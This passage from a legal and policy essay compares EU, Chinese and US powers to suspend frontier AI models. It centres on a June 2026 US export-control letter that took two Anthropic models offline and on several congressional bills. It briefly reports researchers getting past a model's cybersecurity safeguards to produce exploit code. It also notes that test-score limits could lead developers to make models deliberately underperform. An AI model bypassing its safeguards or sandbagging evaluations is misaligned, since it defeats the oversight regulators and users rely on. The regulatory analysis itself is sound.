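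The restriction has to match the danger. A pause on new downloads, like DeepSeek's in South Korea, would be a poor response here, because attackers may already have accounts. Limiting the command tools to customers whose identity the provider has checked would work better, and security firms could keep using the model for defence. The ability to find flaws in software is harder to isolate, because a model that has it is usually good at ordinary programming too. A filter strict enough to stop attacks may therefore also block many harmless requests. If the provider cannot find a restriction that works in tests, the case for full suspension is stronger.

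A regulator can also lift an order conditionally. When the Garante agreed to let ChatGPT return, it reserved the right to take urgent action again if OpenAI carried out the conditions badly. Lifting an order early is less risky for a regulator that can reimpose it quickly.

In the invented case, the Commission could combine most of these designs under the existing rules. It could order the provider to switch off the command tools on day 1, hear the provider on day 3 and make the order expire on day 15. Meanwhile, the AI Office would run its own tests. If they confirmed the danger and the provider had no adequate fix, the Commission could request the model's withdrawal with much better evidence than it had on day 0. The ten working days for a full hearing would have passed by then, as long as the Commission had given notice of the possible withdrawal at the start.

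## How the foreign powers compare with US proposals

The United States has no statute written to restrict frontier AI models, but in June 2026 its government used export-control law to take two of them offline worldwide within hours. No foreign government is known to have stopped a leading model because of its abilities. Several bills in Congress would create powers specifically to restrict frontier models. Any that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse.

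### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had filters against dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

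The letter required a licence to export the models rather than formally banning them. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the requirement covered sending the models abroad, transferring them between or within foreign countries, and releasing them to foreigners in the United States. Anthropic could apply for licences, but that was hardly practical for a product used by the general public. Wilful violations of export-control law can bring up to 20 years in prison, which helps explain why the company complied the same evening. By comparison, a provider that refuses an EU request under Article 93 risks only a fine, and only after lengthy proceedings.

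The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes what it calls the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. It advises businesses to look for indirect as well as direct uses, such as a sales tool that sends requests to Fable 5 in the background.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

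Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence. These letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a regulation. Commerce had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cited two provisions. The first, section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, addresses the risk of an item being put to military-intelligence use. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that this section concerns users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, whereas the letter covered all foreign nationals. The letter also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

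The second provision, section 4817 of title 50 of the US Code, covers emerging technologies essential to national security. It expressly allows interim controls by letter, but only on technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with a public comment period. Commerce had probably not put frontier models through that process. In May 2025, it had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have put model weights on the control list.

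Even if the models were controlled technology, Commerce had to show that using them remotely was an export. The weights of a hosted model stay on the provider's servers, and the customer receives only an answer. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export", but only if the company releases the technology itself. The *Harvard Law Review* essay cites a 2016 rule in which Commerce said that potential access to technology is not a release. Commerce had also classified cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations.

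Commerce could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. The essay compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs. Such reconstruction is possible but laborious, and the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

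The law professor Alan Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he called the legal framework plausible on its face because the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. A model's answer might meet that definition if it helped someone build a tool for cyberattacks. But this argument supports controls on particular answers better than a ban on all foreign access. Rozenshtein also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law went that far. He wrote the day before the letter became public, while the *Harvard Law Review* essay could draw on its text. The essay's conclusion that the legal basis was novel and uncertain is more convincing.

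Export law was also poorly suited to the danger. The government was worried about a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, which would work as well for a criminal in Ohio as for one in Moscow. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. If providers build reliable nationality checks, a similar letter could cut off every customer in Europe while leaving a dangerous model available throughout the United States.

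### Notice, reasons and the return of access

Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave a different account. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Both accounts of the notice could be true, since officials may have warned the company informally and then sent a letter that gave no reasons. EU law would have required the authority to state its exact grounds, even in an emergency.

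The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous the technique was. Sacks said it made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outsiders can check it by repeating the test on the several models that were public.

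Access came back in stages:

- On 26 June, Commerce allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that this included their foreign employees and Anthropic's own.
- On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, Commerce dropped the licence requirement for both models.
- On 1 July, Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users around the world.

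Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government, among other things, to report security risks and work with officials on how to release current and future models (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Commerce reserved the right to require licences again if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

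Anthropic's promises resemble a settlement under the EU's Article 93, but they extended to models the company had not yet built, whereas EU commitments must address a systemic risk of a particular model. Anthropic offered the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, so officials could test them before release. An emergency order about one model therefore helped produce something close to a pre-release review, though no statute required one.

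### What review was open

The Export Control Reform Act, which authorises the regulations, exempts nearly all decisions made under it from the main parts of the Administrative Procedure Act (section 4821, official text on govinfo). The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires federal agencies to consult the public on new rules and lets courts set aside arbitrary decisions. The letter had no expiry date and would have stayed in force until Commerce sent another one.

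Anthropic could have appealed within the Commerce Department. Under the export regulations, appeals go to the under secretary for industry and security, who decides whether to hold an informal hearing. The under secretary would have been reviewing a letter signed by his superior, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

On 23 June, an Anthropic customer, the San Jose software company Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court in Washington to annul the order. Legion is American, but it built its product on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers in Canada. It described its harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). US courts, like EU courts, normally require irreparable harm before they suspend an order. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which probably left the court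 with little to decide.

Legion would have struggled even with the better reading of the law. In *Changji Esquel* (2022), a textile company challenged its place on a trade blacklist. The federal appeals court in Washington held that courts can still stop export-control decisions that exceed the agency's powers, but the company had to show that the agency had violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute. Whether using a chatbot counts as an export is an open question, so Commerce might have won despite having the weaker argument. Legion also relied on a legal protection for informational materials, but that comes from a different statute, on economic sanctions.

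In the US, Legion, a customer, could bring its own case by pointing to the harm the order had done it. A company in the EU that builds on a withdrawn model would find it harder to sue, because it would first have to meet the strict test of direct and individual concern.

In its statement, Anthropic supported a statutory process for blocking unsafe releases, provided that the process was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The lack of published criteria also fed suspicion about motives. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the order as further punishment for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Commerce had set no standard against which anyone could test that suspicion.

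### The bills before Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make testing a condition of release. It would cover systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as South Korea's. Developers would have to join a testing programme at the Energy Department and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Those that did not comply could not release their systems and would owe at least $1 million for each day of violation.

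The bill would bar a developer that refused to cooperate from releasing its model, even a safe one, until it complied. The energy secretary could not reject a system for doing badly in the tests, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a dangerous model. The test results would inform a plan for permanent regulation, which the secretary would have to send to Congress within 360 days. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

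Three later proposals go further. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) in Transformer, a publication on AI policy.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Officials would not need evidence of danger to hold a model back while they reviewed it. The bill is the closest US equivalent to China's filing procedure, although the Chinese procedure focuses on content.

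Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bipartisan FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the bill as the core of a 269-page discussion draft from seven weeks earlier. The July bill, numbered H.R. 9925 (Restrepo 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*), included audits, incident reports and an emergency power. Scott Peters, one of its sponsors, presented it as a replacement for a "fifty-state patchwork" of rules, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Obernolte's office. Trahan's later revision would leave stronger state laws in place.

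Transformer notes that the revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, although the government could still block a dangerous model. The regulator would therefore have to base a block mainly on the danger itself, not on a broken federal standard. The EU has a similar dispute over whether the Commission can request a model's withdrawal when the developer has broken no rule. A power to act without a breach can deal with unforeseen dangers, but developers cannot easily predict when the government will use it.

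The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft that its sponsors have not formally introduced. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast models' capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028, by which time developers would probably have released and replaced several generations of models.

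*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September 2026 Senate draft that combines a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm. The draft would also override state AI laws. It may be the bill linked to Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, also from that month. A duty of care would let the government base its action on a breach of that duty, and courts have long experience of deciding what counts as reasonable care. But they usually decide this after an accident, with evidence that a regulator would not have beforehand.

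Unlike the June directive, orders under a new AI statute would fall under the Administrative Procedure Act unless Congress exempted them. A developer could ask a federal court to set aside a final order as arbitrary or beyond the agency's powers, and to suspend it in the meantime. The Act also defines licences broadly enough to include an approval to release a model. Before withdrawing a licence, an agency must normally give the holder written notice and a chance to correct the problem. It can skip this if the holder acted wilfully or if public health, interest or safety requires it.

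The US Constitution also sets minimum procedures, because the government may not take property without due process. In *Hodel* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a dangerous mine immediately. The mine's owner could get a prompt hearing afterwards, and officials had five days to answer a request for temporary relief. A law on urgent AI orders could follow the same pattern.

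An article in the national-security publication War on the Rocks proposes a narrow emergency power with written findings, strict time limits, proportionality and court review. It also warns that courts might apply the major questions doctrine to AI, which would require an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. An explicit statute would meet that test much better than the export regulations did.

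### Triggers and safeguards

In this table, "general rules" means the Administrative Procedure Act and the minimum that the Constitution requires, which would apply unless a bill's final text changed the procedure.

| Power | Status | Trigger | Who decides | Strongest step | Hearing first | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 93 | In force | "Necessary and appropriate"; need for a breach disputed | The Commission | Request for withdrawal or recall | Ten working days, unless urgent | EU courts, probably before any fine |
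| EU, interim measure | In force, legal basis disputed | Urgency and an apparent breach | The Commission | Order to keep a model off the market | Yes, unless too urgent | EU courts |
| China, content rules | In force | Prohibited content or another breach | The CAC and other authorities | Suspension, closure or loss of licence | Yes for heavy penalties; unclear for other suspensions | Chinese courts, seldom used |
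| China, deep synthesis rules | In force | Relatively large information-security risk | The CAC and other authorities | Suspension of services | No right if the step is corrective | Chinese courts, seldom used |
| US, export-control letter | Used in June 2026, then lifted | Claimed national-security risk | Commerce Department | Licence requirement for all foreign access | No | Very limited |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Not law | Release without taking part in testing | Energy Department | Ban on release and daily penalties | General rules | General rules |
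| MONITOR Act | Not law | Release of an advanced model | New Commerce regulator | Refusal of approval | General rules | General rules |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Not law | Dangerous model | New Commerce regulator | Block on the model | General rules | General rules |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Dangerous model or capability growth | New Commerce regulator | Block, or limits on capability growth | General rules | General rules |
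| September Senate draft | Not law | Unsafe model | Federal government | Block on release | General rules | General rules |

The export-control letter had the weakest safeguards in the table and was the fastest in practice. But stating reasons, setting an expiry date and giving Anthropic a hearing afterwards would not have delayed the shutdown.

### Approval before release or action afterwards

An approval system makes the developer wait while officials check a model, whereas the EU's system leaves the model available while officials collect evidence against it. The difference matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. Refusing approval may be the only restriction that works on such a model, which is the best argument for a scheme like the MONITOR Act.

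Pre-release review delays safe models as well as dangerous ones. Lawfare reports that more than 700 generative AI models had completed China's filing procedure by the end of 2025, so such review need not stop an industry from growing. That figure is evidence that the Chinese system can process many applications, but not that it catches dangerous abilities. An American regulator would review far fewer frontier models, but each review would be much harder. If a review took three months and the model's successor was due in six, the developer would lose half of the model's time at the frontier.

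Approval would not have prevented the Fable 5 dispute. Anthropic worked with the US government and others for weeks before the launch to test the model's safeguards, and Amazon's researchers still found a way around one of them. A regulator that had approved Fable 5 would have needed a second power to suspend or withdraw the approval. It might also have been reluctant to use that power so soon, because that would have meant admitting its review had missed something.

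Rules that require approval before release don't cover unreleased models. The July attack on Hugging Face involved an unreleased OpenAI model, which would not yet have needed approval. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's ban on release has the same gap, because a company can use a system internally without releasing it.

Powers that apply after release can respond to evidence from actual use. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Baeza Garcia reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026) that a House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. A complete system would need powers that apply both before and after release, as in medicines regulation, where a company needs approval to sell a drug and the regulator can withdraw that approval if new side effects appear.

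### Capability or content as the trigger

Most Chinese orders concern something a service has produced, whereas the US proposals mainly concern what a model could do. Unlawful content is easier to prove than a dangerous capability, as the Grok cases showed, but an order that depends on it may come too late to prevent a cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon. A power based on content is also easier to use for censorship, because the government decides which content is forbidden.

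The Fable 5 dispute exposed a difficulty with capability triggers, which is what to compare the model with. The government treated the ability to find and exploit flaws as dangerous in itself. Anthropic argued that Fable 5 added no danger because weaker models could do the same. It has proposed scoring each method of bypassing safeguards on four criteria:

- how far the method takes a user beyond existing tools;
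- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it;
- how easily others can find it.

A regulator could use similar criteria to decide when to act. Amazon's finding would probably have scored low on the first criterion. Anthropic is developing the framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so the supervised companies would largely write the standard.

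Comparing a model with existing tools also works poorly if three companies release equally dangerous models in the same month, because each can argue that its model adds nothing to what the other two already offer. A regulator would also need a fixed limit on abilities, such as breaking into a defended company network without human help, and the power to act against all three models at once. The June letter named only Anthropic's models, and Rozenshtein mentions reports that the government had no plans to restrict others with comparable abilities.

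Computing thresholds avoid these arguments and can help decide which models to test. But they would be a poor basis for taking a model off the market, because they measure how large a model is rather than how dangerous it is.

### Control of development or of one market

Most frontier developers are American, so a US law can reach the laboratories where they train their models. *The FRONTIER Act*, the July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers both "development and deployment", according to its opening line. The SAFE AI Act would go furthest, since it would put evaluators inside companies, where they could see a model before anyone outside did. They might have noticed the summer's incidents while the tests were still running. The European Commission cannot station evaluators in a developer's offices, and lawyers dispute whether the EU's AI Act covers such tests.

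Neither EU nor Chinese law has an equivalent of the SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth. Such limits would be hard to enforce. A cap on training computation is fairly easy to check, but it would not limit improvements from better methods and data. A limit based on test scores would cover those improvements, but it would give developers a reason to make their models deliberately do worse on the tests. Evaluators inside the company would make this cheating harder, so the draft's two most unusual powers, limiting capability growth and placing evaluators inside companies, depend on each other.

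US control over AI development does not extend to foreign developers. If DeepSeek released a dangerous model in China, the US government could restrict access and sales within the United States, but it could not inspect the training or have the weights deleted. The EU is in much the same position with OpenAI.

An American order can matter more to customers outside the United States than one from their own government. The June letter cut off users in Paris and Seoul from Fable 5 without any decision by a French or Korean authority, and those users had no right to be heard. When Commerce first eased the controls, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to some US organisations and was still negotiating access for international partners. The European Commission had warned that the controls should not be discriminatory, but it had no power to make an American company supply a model.

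The same imbalance would exist under the bills. The EU could still keep a US-approved model off the European market, but if the US refused approval and the developer could not release the model anywhere, European regulators would have nothing to decide.
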